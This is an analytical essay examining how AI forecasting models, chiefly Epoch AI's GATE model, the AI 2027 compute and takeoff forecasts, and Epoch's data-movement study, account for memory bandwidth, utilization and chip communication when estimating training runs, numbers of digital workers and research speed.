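$$\frac{\dot{H}}{H} = \theta_H H^{-\phi_H} I_H^{\lambda_H} \times \frac{\log H^{\max} - \log H}{\log H^{\max} - \log H(0)}$$

The default exponents are $\lambda_H = 0.14$ and $\phi_H = 0.077$. Doubling research spending speeds up progress by 10%, while each doubling of $H$ slows it by 5% because improvements become harder to find. Epoch set $\theta_H$ so that hardware efficiency initially grows by 27.5% a year, which doubles it about every 2.5 years.

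The value of $\phi_H$ relies on Davidson's estimate of returns to hardware research, which compares growth in GPU FLOP/\$ from 2006 to 2022 with growth in research inputs. Research that doubled memory bandwidth but left FLOP/\$ unchanged would count as no progress.

The last factor in the equation falls from 1 to 0 as efficiency approaches $H^{\max}$, which is $10^{23}$ operations per year per dollar, five orders of magnitude above the starting efficiency. Epoch derived this limit from energy use. At best, current transistor technology might allow about $5 \times 10^{15}$ operations per joule. If electricity fell to \$0.01 per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy $3.6 \times 10^8$ joules and therefore roughly $10^{24}$ operations. Spreading the cost over ten years gives $10^{23}$ per year.

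That energy figure is for 4-bit numbers, while the H100's starting figure is for 16-bit numbers. With Epoch's 16-bit estimate of $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations per joule, the limit would be about ten times lower.

### Software, training and digital workers

Software efficiency, $S$, turns physical operations into effective ones. Effective compute is

$$C = S \times \left(\frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{Q^{\max}}\right)^{-1}$$

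$Q^{\max}$ is $2 \times 10^{38}$ operations per year, a limit set by how much heat the Earth can shed. It is ten orders of magnitude above the starting stock, so effective compute stays close to $S \times Q$ for a long time. $S$ starts at 1 in 2025, initially grows by 70% a year, and has a default limit of 10,000. It responds to research spending as hardware efficiency does, except that software improvements apply to every chip in the stock and hardware improvements only to new chips.

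The planner then divides effective compute between training, $D$, and running AI on each automated task, $C_{I,i}$:

$$D + \int_0^1 C_{I,i}\, di \le C$$

The index $i$ runs from the easiest task, 0, to the hardest, 1. GATE adds up all the training compute over the years as if it went into one continuous run, $C_T$. Epoch argues that this makes little difference, since training grows so fast that recent years dominate the total. The number of digital workers on a task is the inference compute it receives divided by $R_i$, the compute needed to match one human worker for a year:

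$$R_i = \max\left(1, \frac{K_i}{C_T}\right)^m \times 10^{\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 i}$$

Here $K_i$ is the training compute at which AI can do the task with the least inference compute. With the default of $m = 2$, a model trained with a tenth of that compute needs 100 times as much inference. GATE caps this increase at a factor of $10^5$, which is enough to make up for a training shortfall of 2.5 orders of magnitude.

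| Quantity | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for full automation | $10^{36.5}$ | Central estimate from Cotra's report; GATE allows $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$ |
| Largest training run, start of 2025 | $5 \times 10^{25}$ | Google's Gemini Ultra |
| Distance over which automation rises | 5.9 orders of magnitude | 55% of the gap between the two figures above; Epoch expects substantial automation after about a decade of scaling |
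| Inference per worker-year, easiest task | $10^{15}$ | An early character-recognition network reading 20 characters per second |
| Inference per worker-year, hardest task | $10^{24}$ | Carlsmith's figure for the brain, raised by one to two orders of magnitude |
| Trade-off between training and inference, $m$ | 2 | Epoch's earlier research on the trade-off |

GATE starts with 10% of tasks already automated. The share begins to rise once training compute, including the boost from extra inference, passes about $10^{30.6}$, and it grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100% at $10^{36.5}$. With the full inference boost of 2.5 orders of magnitude, the training run itself has to reach about $10^{28}$ to automate the first new tasks and $10^{34}$ to automate the last.

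### What a single stock implies

In the planner's budget, one operation of training compute exchanges for exactly one operation of inference compute. On real chips, text generation often waits for memory and training usually doesn't. If $u_T$ and $u_I$ are the utilization rates for training and inference, the budget should be

$$\frac{D}{u_T} + \frac{1}{u_I}\int_0^1 C_{I,i}\, di \le C$$

GATE is the special case in which both rates equal 1. If they were equal but lower, the planner would have less compute. If they differed, moving compute from one use to the other would change the total.

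Suppose the planner moves 1,000 H100s from training to inference for a year. At peak speed they do $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations in that time, and GATE uses this figure both before and after the move. The table assumes 40% utilization for training and bases text generation on the earlier Llama 3 8B calculations. The last column shows how many digital workers the chips could run on a task halfway along GATE's scale, which takes about $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations per worker-year at 2025 software efficiency.

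| Use of the 1,000 chips | Utilization | Usable operations per year | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either use, according to GATE | 100% | $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 990,000 |
| Training | 40% | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ | none |
| Generation, 300 users with 500 tokens each | 45% | $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ | 440,000 |
| Generation, 100 users with 4,000 tokens each | 8% | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 79,000 |
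| Generation, one user | 0.3% | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 3,300 |

The move loses no usable operations when conversations are short, but with 4,000 tokens of context it loses four fifths of them, and GATE overstates the number of digital workers more than twelvefold. A service that also processes long prompts would do better than 8% overall, because that work is compute-bound.

GATE's runtime compute requirements don't already allow for this loss, because Epoch based them on the number of operations that a small neural network and the brain actually perform. A chip at 8% utilization therefore needs more than twelve times as long as GATE assumes to do the same work.

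A planner who knew about the loss could avoid some of it by training a better model that needs less inference. Take one task for which the largest model is still undertrained. With $m = 2$, inference falls with the square of training compute, so the total chip time for training compute $x$ is

$$\frac{x}{u_T} + \frac{A}{u_I x^2}$$

where $A$ depends on the task and the number of workers. The cheapest choice satisfies $x^3 = 2A\,u_T/u_I$. If inference utilization is a fifth of training utilization, the best training run is 1.7 times as large as it would be with equal rates, and the whole job takes 1.7 times as much chip time. If the planner kept the split that is best with equal rates, the job would take 2.3 times as much.

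GATE can account for a constant loss, because a user could raise the compute needed to run every task by a factor of 12 and stay within the range Epoch allows, which is a factor of 100 either side of the default. But the model can't make that requirement rise over time as chips change. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. At those rates, the bandwidth available for each operation halves about every five years, so generation at 8% utilization would fall to about 2% in a decade if the workload stayed the same.

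More recent chips have done better than this trend, as the comparison of the H100 and GB300 showed. Epoch AI's later Inference Performance Index accounts for memory and inter-chip communication when measuring inference capacity. GATE's equations would not reflect either a worsening or an improvement.

The exchange matters most at full automation. In GATE, the main use of training compute is to automate more tasks, so training compute falls to zero once AI can do them all. Every training chip then becomes an inference chip, with no loss in the conversion. Epoch warns that the model probably predicts this period poorly, not because of the exchange but because training might still be useful for tasks beyond human ability.

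### What GATE's modellers say about data movement

The GATE paper mentions the problem once, in its list of limitations. It says that a single measure of effective compute can't distinguish sequential steps from steps that many chips can do in parallel. It cites work by Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, and David Schneider-Joseph suggesting that data movement and latency could severely limit training beyond about $10^{28}$ to $10^{31}$ FLOP. The paper adds that automation could therefore arrive earlier or later than GATE predicts.

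This limit could affect most of the automation in the model. Even with software at its limit of 10,000 and the maximum help from inference, the training run for the last task needs at least $10^{30}$ physical operations. With the same software but no extra inference, it needs more than $10^{32}$. GATE's equations still allow training to grow past $10^{31}$ at no additional cost.

The caveat is about training. The limitations don't mention memory bandwidth, memory capacity, utilization or what limits the speed of inference. In its discussion of costs, GATE mentions that large clusters need high-speed interconnects, cooling and power, but the default price is for a single H100. A table of fundamental limits on computing includes the speed of light and Amdahl's law, but neither appears in the equations. Amdahl's law describes how much parallel hardware can speed up a task that has some sequential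 steps.

GATE defends its reliance on compute in an appendix. It cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1976 that computer vision had 1.6 million times less processing power than the human visual cortex. At the pace of Moore's law, closing that gap would take about 40 years, and computer vision did reach roughly human performance on schedule. The appendix also cites scaling laws, which predict a language model's performance from its size and training data. It acknowledges that effective compute ignores the difference between sequential and parallel work, that an algorithm may help more at one scale than another, and that reducing the compute needed for existing abilities is different from creating new ones. It doesn't discuss memory, networking or utilization.

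Scaling laws are good evidence that more training operations produce a more capable model. They apply to operations already performed, regardless of how long the chips waited for data. GATE also depends on a relationship between the chips a planner buys and the operations those chips perform, and the appendix contains no evidence for that relationship.

### Could another constraint stand in for bandwidth?

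GATE's adjustment costs could represent some memory shortages. If memory makers couldn't build factories fast enough, chips would cost more during a rapid expansion, as the formula describes. But too little bandwidth slows a chip however slowly the stock grows. If investment only replaced worn-out chips, the planner would pay 2.3 times the list price instead of ten times or more, but the chips would wait just as long for data. Adjustment costs also make compute equally expensive for training and inference, so they give the planner no reason to favour either.

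The limit on hardware efficiency looks more promising because it applies only to new chips, which are the ones that would have the worse balance of arithmetic to bandwidth. Epoch AI acknowledges in its documentation that other bottlenecks might bind before energy does, and lets users set the limit anywhere from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$.

Lowering the limit has little effect in the near term, however. If research keeps the underlying growth rate at 27.5%, hardware efficiency rises 11.5-fold in ten years with the default limit and 9.7-fold with the lowest one, which is 16% less. Over the same ten years, the older hardware trends would cut bandwidth per operation by almost three quarters. A user could choose an even lower limit to match the loss in inference, but this would slow training by the same amount.

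A more direct fix would be to track bytes per second per dollar alongside $H$ and use it to build up a second stock. Whichever stock ran out first would then limit inference. Training would need a similar limit for interconnect.

### The reviews and Epoch's own doubts

Neither of the two outside reviewers raised memory or networking. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE's distinction between software, which improves all existing chips, and hardware, which improves only new ones. He said that, to his knowledge, nobody had modelled this before. He considered some assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and wanted a clearer justification for the trade-off between training and inference.

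Golub pointed out that the largest models usually have the highest price per token, while in GATE more training never makes a task more expensive to run. He wondered whether larger models made up for the higher price by needing fewer tokens, or whether companies set prices partly to recover their training costs. Memory bandwidth offers another reason for the higher prices, since a model with more active parameters must read more bytes at each generation step. In GATE, the newest model does every automated task, even when a smaller one would be cheaper, and the modellers expect this assumption to make very little difference.

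In his review, Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked of inference compute, "does including it in the model make any difference?" He also noted that GATE has no category for the compute developers use for research experiments, which he thought exceeded the compute for either training or useful inference at the time. He couldn't tell whether the model lets AI speed up chip factory construction.

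GATE's equations partly answer his question about inference. The share of tasks that AI can do depends on the training run, with a fixed boost for inference, and not on how many chips are available to run AI. Overvaluing inference therefore directly inflates the number of digital workers, but it changes the pace of automation only indirectly, through output, investment and the planner's choice of how much to train. Epoch AI's documentation lists the training requirement, the FLOP gap and the returns to hardware and software research as the parameters that matter most. Running costs aren't on the list, but Epoch based the list on experience with the model and had not yet published a sensitivity analysis.

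Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, reports that in the first results the default planner immediately puts about 20% of world output, nearly \$20 trillion a year, into AI. It calls this unrealistic and recommends reading the results as a qualitative description.

Three months later, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) put the model's optimal investment for 2025 at \$25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho thought its forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 was extremely unlikely. Optional additions to the model, which account for investor uncertainty and for research benefits that companies can't capture, lowered initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the real figure.

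Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main cause of the discrepancy. They suggested regulation, taxes, the cost of automating physical work and investor psychology, and accepted that GATE might be misspecified in ways that investors can see. They didn't consider data movement, which is probably a small part of the explanation. The planner invests more than 100 times the \$200 billion that Epoch assumes companies spent, and a twelvefold loss in inference is well within the range that GATE allows for the compute needed to run AI. Epoch AI (2026) still listed calibration against real-world data as future work.

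## The AI 2027 compute forecast: operations for training, bandwidth for running copies

GATE lets a planner exchange training compute for inference compute one for one. The compute forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario does not allow this exchange for one important use, running AI researchers. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligence by December. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

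Romeo Dean, a co-author of AI 2027, estimated how much computing power OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, would have. His *Compute Forecast* (2025) measures chips and training runs by arithmetic speed, then uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI researchers the company could run and at what speed.

### Counting the chips

Dean converts every chip into H100-equivalents using total processing performance, a measure from US export controls that multiplies peak operations per second by the bit length of the numbers used. He expects the world's stock to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or 2.25-fold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.35 a year and more chips a factor of 1.65.

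In this part of the forecast, memory limits how many chips manufacturers can make. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the arithmetic units, and advanced packaging to connect the two. Dean expects supplies of HBM and advanced packaging to each grow 1.65-fold a year. The factor of 1.35 for better chips reflects only the trend in arithmetic speed, so a chip with more bandwidth but the same peak speed would count as no better.

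### From bandwidth to copies

In the first quarter of 2027, OpenBrain has 7 million H100-equivalents and uses 6% of them, about 400,000, to run AI researchers. Dean assumes that this compute comes from 4,000 specialized inference chips that the company designs itself. Each chip has the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s, the memory bandwidth of 200 (720 TB/s), and 17.8 TB of memory.

The model has 10 trillion parameters. Dean started from an estimate of 200 billion for GPT-4o and multiplied it by the square root of a 1,000-fold increase in training compute, which gives 6.3 trillion before rounding up. At 4 bits each, 10 trillion parameters take up 5 TB. Each copy also needs its own key-value cache. With 20,000 tokens of context, a layer width of 50,000 and 250 layers, Dean's formula is

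$$20{,}000 \times 50{,}000 \times 250 \times 2 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 25 \text{ GB}$$

The 2 stands for the two kinds of data in the cache (keys and values), the 0.1 for a design that shares cached data within a layer, and the 0.5 for half a byte per number.

If $k$ chips share one instance of the model and serve $B$ copies, each copy runs at

$$\text{tokens per second} = \frac{720\,k}{5 + 0.025\,B}$$

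with bandwidth in TB/s above the line and, below it, the TB of parameters and caches read at each step. Dean works through two extremes for 1,000 chips. With one chip per instance and 440 copies on each, the most that fit in memory, OpenBrain gets 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second. With ten chips per instance and ten copies on each, it gets only 1,000 copies, but they run at about 1,350 tokens per second.

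Dean's forecast for early 2027 lies between these: 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second, around 20 times human thinking speed. He doesn't list the arrangement behind it, but four chips per instance and 300 copies per instance reproduce both figures. With that arrangement, the 4,000 chips hold 1,000 instances, each reading 12.5 TB per step from memory that delivers 2,880 TB/s.

A footnote gives the chip 360 memory stacks of 24 GB, which adds up to 8.6 TB instead of 17.8 TB. The smaller figure would cut the 440 copies per chip to about 70, but it wouldn't affect the central forecast, because four chips would still have plenty of room for 12.5 TB.

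The choice of chip matters more. Dean lists Nvidia's R200 generation at 6 times the H100's arithmetic speed and 5.3 times its bandwidth. If OpenBrain used those chips for its 400,000 H100-equivalents, it would have less than half the bandwidth, and the 300,000 copies would run at about 100 tokens per second. The inference chip also costs less, at \$3,000 per H100-equivalent of bandwidth, compared with \$17,000 for the best Nvidia chip in his table. Dean attributes this partly to OpenBrain not paying a chip designer's profit margin.

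Dean mostly leaves communication between chips out of his curves and thinks including it is unlikely to change them much. That seems about right for the central case. If each of the 250 layers needed three synchronizations of 1.5 microseconds, as Davies and colleagues assumed for large groups of chips, every token would take an extra 1.1 milliseconds, and the speed would fall from 230 to about 180 tokens per second. At the fast extreme, it would fall from 1,350 to around 540. Speed rises in proportion to bandwidth in Dean's formula, but only with the cube root of bandwidth in Epoch AI's inference model.

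### The same estimate from operations alone

An estimate based only on operations ignores the caches and the memory. Each token takes two operations per parameter, so one copy of the 10-trillion-parameter model at 230 tokens per second needs $4.6 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s. The 400,000 H100-equivalents deliver $4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/s at 16 bits, enough for 87,000 copies. The table repeats this calculation for the rest of 2027 at Dean's speeds, assuming that peak FLOP/s doubles each time the number of bits halves.

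| Quarter of 2027 | Parameters | Tokens per second | Copies, from bandwidth (Dean) | Copies at 16-bit peak | At 8-bit peak | At 4-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 trillion | 230 | 300,000 | 87,000 | 174,000 | 348,000 |
| Second | 10 trillion | 290 | 400,000 | 103,000 | 207,000 | 414,000 |
| Third | 5 trillion | 360 | 500,000 | 222,000 | 444,000 | 889,000 |
| Fourth | 2 trillion | 430 | 600,000 | 581,000 | 1,160,000 | 2,330,000 |

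For early 2027, the bandwidth calculation gives a higher number than the operations calculation, even though memory bandwidth is usually what limits text generation. The bandwidth number would be lower only if the chips did their arithmetic in 4-bit numbers and reached 86% of their peak 4-bit speed, about twice the share of peak that large training runs achieve.

This happens because Dean combines a large batch, very compact parameters and a chip with unusually high bandwidth. His central case does about 480 operations per byte, and the inference chip becomes compute-bound at about 280 with 8-bit arithmetic. Dean checked the memory and communication limits but not the arithmetic limit. With 8-bit arithmetic, that limit allows at most 174,000 copies in the first quarter, so his figure is too high by a factor of at least 1.7.

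By the fourth quarter, the model is a fifth of the size and each token takes a fifth of the arithmetic. Bandwidth is then the tighter limit at 8 bits. (Dean's summary gives about a million copies at 500 words per second for the end of the year, well above the figures in his detailed table.)

Using peak speed makes the FLOP method look better than it is, though. Dean assumes elsewhere that OpenAI's public service achieved about 10% utilization in 2024. At that rate, the 8-bit estimate for the first quarter would be 17,000 copies, 17 times fewer than his bandwidth calculation gives. The real advantage of working with bandwidth is that a forecaster can't work out from operations alone whether 10% or 80% is the right rate for a given chip and batch size.

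### How the copies enter research speed

The scenario's estimate of research speed comes from a companion document, *Takeoff Forecast*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025). In that forecast, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens per second, using 5% of 10 million H100-equivalents. *Takeoff Forecast* treats these copies as equivalent to 50,000 agents that each finish tasks 30 times faster than the best humans. An agent may use several copies at once.

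By these numbers, OpenBrain has enough compute to run a "superhuman AI researcher", which Kokotajlo and Lifland define as an AI that matches the best human researcher, works 30 times faster and runs in 30 times the numbers. They estimate separately that such an AI would speed up software progress 25-fold. One of their methods multiplies factors for speed, numbers and skill. Researchers working 30 times faster would have a thirtieth of the compute for each subjective hour. Based on informal surveys, they estimate that this would cut progress to about 22% of the 30-fold rate, leaving a factor of 7. Having 30 times as many researchers contributes a factor of 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best contributes 2.5. A penalty for lack of diversity brings the total to 26.

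So research speed is much less sensitive to bandwidth than the number of copies is. If we use a power law to interpolate between no speedup and Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures, halving the agents' speed lowers the factor of 7 to about 4.7, and halving their number lowers the factor of 3 to about 2.4. If bandwidth were half the estimate, research would then be between a fifth and a third slower than forecast. That error is noticeable but small compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's range of 8 to 139 for the total speedup.

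The main limit in their estimate is compute for experiments, which Dean measures in FLOP. By the fourth quarter of 2027, experiments take 35% of OpenBrain's compute and running AI researchers takes 6%. Another 22% goes to generating synthetic training data and 13% to outside customers. Both involve generating a lot of text, but Dean budgets for them in H100-equivalents of arithmetic. Training takes 20%, and 95% of that is post-training, where models often generate long attempts at a task before learning from them. Dean allows for this by assuming 20% utilization, compared with 35% for pre-training. Bandwidth therefore determines only the 6% of the budget used to run AI researchers, though it probably limits much more of the work.

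### The case for finer-grained tracking

Adding bandwidth to a compute forecast may not be enough. In 2026 two researchers argued on a forum that forecasters should model each type of chip separately, with its own manufacturing limits and uses, instead of extrapolating a few headline figures. One of their examples is disaggregated inference, in which some chips process prompts and others generate text. Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, announced in 2025, uses it. Operators can get more tokens from the same peak FLOP/s and bandwidth by matching each group of chips to its work.

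The forum post's other main example is chips built around on-chip memory. Groq's LPU has no HBM, so it scores zero on HBM bandwidth, yet it moves data at 150 TB/s, compared with 8 TB/s for Nvidia's B200. Nvidia has paid \$20 billion to license Groq's technology.

Dean's own figures show that a forecast in bandwidth-equivalents alone can get a comparison between chips badly wrong. He lists a wafer-sized Cerebras chip, projected for 2027, with the bandwidth of 9,500 H100s and a price of \$3–4 million. It costs about an eighth as much per unit of bandwidth as OpenBrain's inference chip. But each running copy needs a 25 GB cache, and the Cerebras chip holds only 72 GB, too little for three copies. Storing the caches for 300,000 copies would take more than 100,000 of these chips and cost over \$300 billion, while OpenBrain's 4,000 inference chips cost \$2.4 billion. Kokotajlo and Lifland give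 such chips a modest role, running a small population of AIs at up to about 2,000 tokens per second.

In a comment on the forum post, a reader asked Kokotajlo what chips without HBM meant for the compute forecast. The reader wanted to know whether packaging would become the main limit on growth, whether companies could run agents more efficiently than Kokotajlo had expected, or whether the forecast already allowed for the new designs. One of the post's authors replied that they thought stacking chips in three dimensions could greatly affect bandwidth and power use, and that they also wanted to hear from Kokotajlo.

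Dean's forecast partly addresses the objection by including on-chip memory and three-dimensional packaging. But OpenBrain's inference chip still needs more HBM per H100-equivalent than Nvidia's R200 generation (3.6 stacks versus about 2). The two researchers expect GPUs to remain dominant until 2028, so they don't think extrapolating from GPUs will cause large errors before then. Their objection applies more to forecasts that run into the 2030s.

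### What the later models assume about hardware

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced its forecasting model in December 2025 with one that has no separate bandwidth calculation. According to a reader's summary in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the new model divides a single stock of compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and automated coders, and a coder's output per unit of compute rises with the effective compute of the AI model. In this respect, the new forecasting model is closer to GATE than the old one was.

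The change probably makes estimates of research speed only slightly less accurate. In the summary, doubling the amount of parallel coding labor has the same effect as making coders about 1.4 times faster, so a twofold error in the compute available to run them changes research speed by 30% at most. The new model adds growth in compute during takeoff, which *Takeoff Forecast* left out, but it doesn't include AI that speeds up chip design or production.

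*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. They also expected growth in training compute to slow. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), added two ways to estimate when AI will automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and one based on AI companies' revenue. It still defined that milestone as a level of effective compute.

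The forecast timelines became much shorter in November. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, and kept only the simulated futures that matched that figure. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. All the forecasters now expect one during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

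They left the model's structure and parameter distributions unchanged, so it still has a single stock of compute. Their simpler methods extend recent trends in research skill, engineers' productivity and the share of work that AI does at Anthropic. Those trends already reflect whatever bandwidth Anthropic had, so these methods are less sensitive to a wrong utilization rate than a forecast built up from chips. But extending the trends assumes that hardware will keep supporting progress as well as it did over the past year.

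### Do the installed chips decide a short takeoff?

If takeoff takes a year or two, long-run hardware trends might hardly matter, because AI companies would mostly use chips that already exist or are on order. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in *Takeoff Forecast* that a company can apply a better algorithm almost immediately, but a better chip design takes a long time to produce in quantity. Their median forecast is that takeoff, from superhuman coder to superintelligence, lasts about a year with no increase in training compute.

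The argument is weaker for chips already built than for chips already designed. If a stock of chips grows by a factor of $g$ each year and none are retired, a share $1 - g^{-t}$ of the stock after $t$ years will have been added since the start. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* calculates that OpenAI's planned data centers could make its compute grow 2.5-fold a year to the end of 2027.

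| Stock of chips | Growth per year | New after one year | New after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, in Dean's forecast | 2.25-fold | 56% | 80% |
| OpenAI, by Epoch AI's calculation | 2.5-fold | 60% | 84% |
| Leading company, in Dean's forecast | 3.4-fold | 71% | 91% |

A single company can also grow by renting existing chips, but the world as a whole can't. Most of the chips in use at the end of even a one-year takeoff would therefore arrive after it began. Companies will have ordered many of them in advance, which makes the supply fairly predictable, but a disruption to deliveries would still matter.

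The argument is much stronger for the balance between arithmetic and bandwidth. Under Epoch AI's older trends, bandwidth per operation falls by about 12% in one year and 23% in two. Only the new chips would have the worse balance, so the decline across the whole stock would be smaller. This is minor compared with a stock that more than doubles every year. For a short takeoff, the balance at the start matters most, and it reflects all the earlier years of chip design.

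OpenBrain's inference chip is an exception. It has more than twice the bandwidth per operation of Nvidia's R200 generation, and Dean projects that the company will use it in the same year that AI starts to help design it. In the scenario, then, new hardware can evidently matter within a year, at least for the 6% of compute that runs the researchers. Lifland similarly said in December 2025 that a year might be long enough for automated chip research and production to make a substantial difference.

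Several critics think new chips drive progress more than the argument implies. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers extra compute for experiments a likely cause of the acceleration at Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, which is consistent with this. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration will last only while new chips keep arriving. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025. In its model, the length of task AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth of compute, so slower chip deliveries would directly slow progress. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* goes further and argues that the buildout of compute sets the pace unless AI finds fundamentally better algorithms.

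The argument also assumes a short takeoff. With Lifland's parameters, the December 2025 model's median time from automated coding to superintelligence was about five years, although his overall estimate was two. Over five years of 2.5-fold annual growth, 99% of the chips would be new, and the older bandwidth trends would have had time to matter. One user of that model found that a change that delayed the start of takeoff also lengthened it from 2.7 years to more than four. The modellers' best guess was that this happened because compute would be growing more slowly by then.

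## Epoch's data-movement model: how large a training run can get

A takeoff that lasts several years would probably involve training runs much larger than today's. Larger runs need more chips, and those chips have to exchange more data. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimate that a three-month run on H100s starts to lose efficiency at about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP because of this data movement. Beyond about $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, they estimate that delays make the run impossible however many chips a developer buys.

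A direct test would take millions of GPUs, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph relied on theory. They did a short calculation by hand, then built a simulation that searches for the fastest way to divide a run among a given number of chips. Both treat a language model as a stack of blocks, each with two large weight matrices, because multiplying by these matrices accounts for most of the arithmetic in training. Both leave out chip failures and the extra data movement of attention, so real runs will probably do somewhat worse than these estimates.

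### Four ways to divide the work

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the chips calculate a gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. The chips then update the parameters. Developers can divide this work among chips in four ways.

With data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a share of the batch, then combine their gradients before every update. With tensor parallelism, chips hold different pieces of the same weight matrix and must add up their partial results after every one or two multiplications, so developers usually use tensor parallelism only among chips with fast links.

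Pipeline parallelism puts different blocks on different chips, and each chip passes its results to the next. This moves little data between chips, but chips late in the pipeline are idle at first. Developers therefore feed the batch through in smaller pieces, called microbatches. With 8 stages and 32 microbatches, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for 7 of every 39 time slots, or 18% of the time. A newer schedule can remove the idle time if there are about twice as many microbatches as stages.

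Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through a few specialized sub-networks ("experts") instead of the whole model. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to move between chips.

| Division into $n$ parts | What the chips exchange | Numbers moved per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients, once per step | $2N(n-1)$ |
| Tensor | Partial results, in every block | about $8bL\sqrt{d f n}$ |
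| Pipeline | Results at each boundary between stages | $2bd(n-1)$ |
| Expert | Tokens on their way to an expert | $2bd(L-1)(n-1)/n$ |

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $b$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $L$ is the number of blocks, and $d$ and $f$ are the two dimensions of a weight matrix. Combining methods of parallelism moves less data than scaling one of them very far. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports that the developers of Falcon-180B combined 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 4,096 GPUs.

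### Why more chips mean less work per byte

Suppose each chip multiplies an $s \times s$ piece of a weight matrix by $s$ tokens. The chip does $2s^3$ operations and moves about $3s^2$ numbers to or from memory. If eight times as many chips split the same model and batch, each chip's share is half as large in every dimension. Each chip then does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data, so it does half as many operations per byte moved.

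An H100 using 8-bit numbers needs an $s$ of about 900 to stay fully busy. Below that, eight times as many chips give only four times the speed. The same reasoning applies to data sent between chips.

A developer can restore the balance with a larger model or a larger batch, but model size alone doesn't grow fast enough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use the "Chinchilla" rule that the best use of a training budget is about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each token takes 6 operations per parameter, so training a model with $N$ parameters takes $120N^2$ FLOP. A model with twice as many parameters takes four times the compute, and finishing it in the same three months takes four times as many chips. But if the batch stays the same size, each step contains only twice as much work to share among those chips.

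### Where utilization starts to fall

The hand calculation looks for the largest cluster that can still run at nearly full speed. It treats a DGX H100, a server containing eight H100s, as a single unit, because the slowest links are the ones between servers. Each server multiplies a $w \times w$ piece of a weight matrix by $q$ tokens at a time. Every block has its own pipeline stage, and each copy of the model processes $2L$ microbatches per step to keep the pipeline full. For a model without experts, the number of servers is

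$$\underbrace{\frac{b}{2Lq}}_{\text{copies of the model}} \times \underbrace{L}_{\text{stages}} \times \underbrace{\frac{N}{2Lw^2}}_{\text{pieces per matrix}} = \frac{bN}{4Lw^2q}$$

Multiplying this by each server's peak speed $P$ and the duration $t$ gives the operations available. Setting the result equal to $120N^2$ gives the largest model, and therefore the largest run:

$$N = \frac{b\,P\,t}{480\,L\,w^2 q} \qquad\qquad T = 120N^2 = \frac{1}{1920}\left(\frac{b}{L}\cdot\frac{P\,t}{w^2 q}\right)^2$$

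Bandwidth determines how small $w$ and $q$ can be. For each group of tokens, a server does $12w^2q$ operations and receives $8wq$ numbers from other servers. It will have to wait for the network unless $w$ is at least $2P/3B_{\text{net}}$, and for memory unless $q$ is at least $P/B_{\text{mem}}$. Both bandwidths are in 16-bit numbers per second. For a DGX H100, which does $7.9 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s, $w$ must be at least about 26,400 and $q$ at least about 590.

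The baseline assumes 100 blocks and a batch of 4 million tokens, the size OpenAI used for GPT-3. With those values and 90 days of training, the largest efficient model has about 12 trillion parameters, and the run takes $1.9 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP on 2.4 million H100s.

The simulation also gives a limit of $2 \times 10^{28}$ for the H100, slightly below the $3 \times 10^{28}$ for the older A100. The limit is the point where utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. Bandwidth did not keep pace with arithmetic for the largest runs, since the H100 server has more than three times the 16-bit speed of the A100 server but only about twice the memory and network bandwidth.

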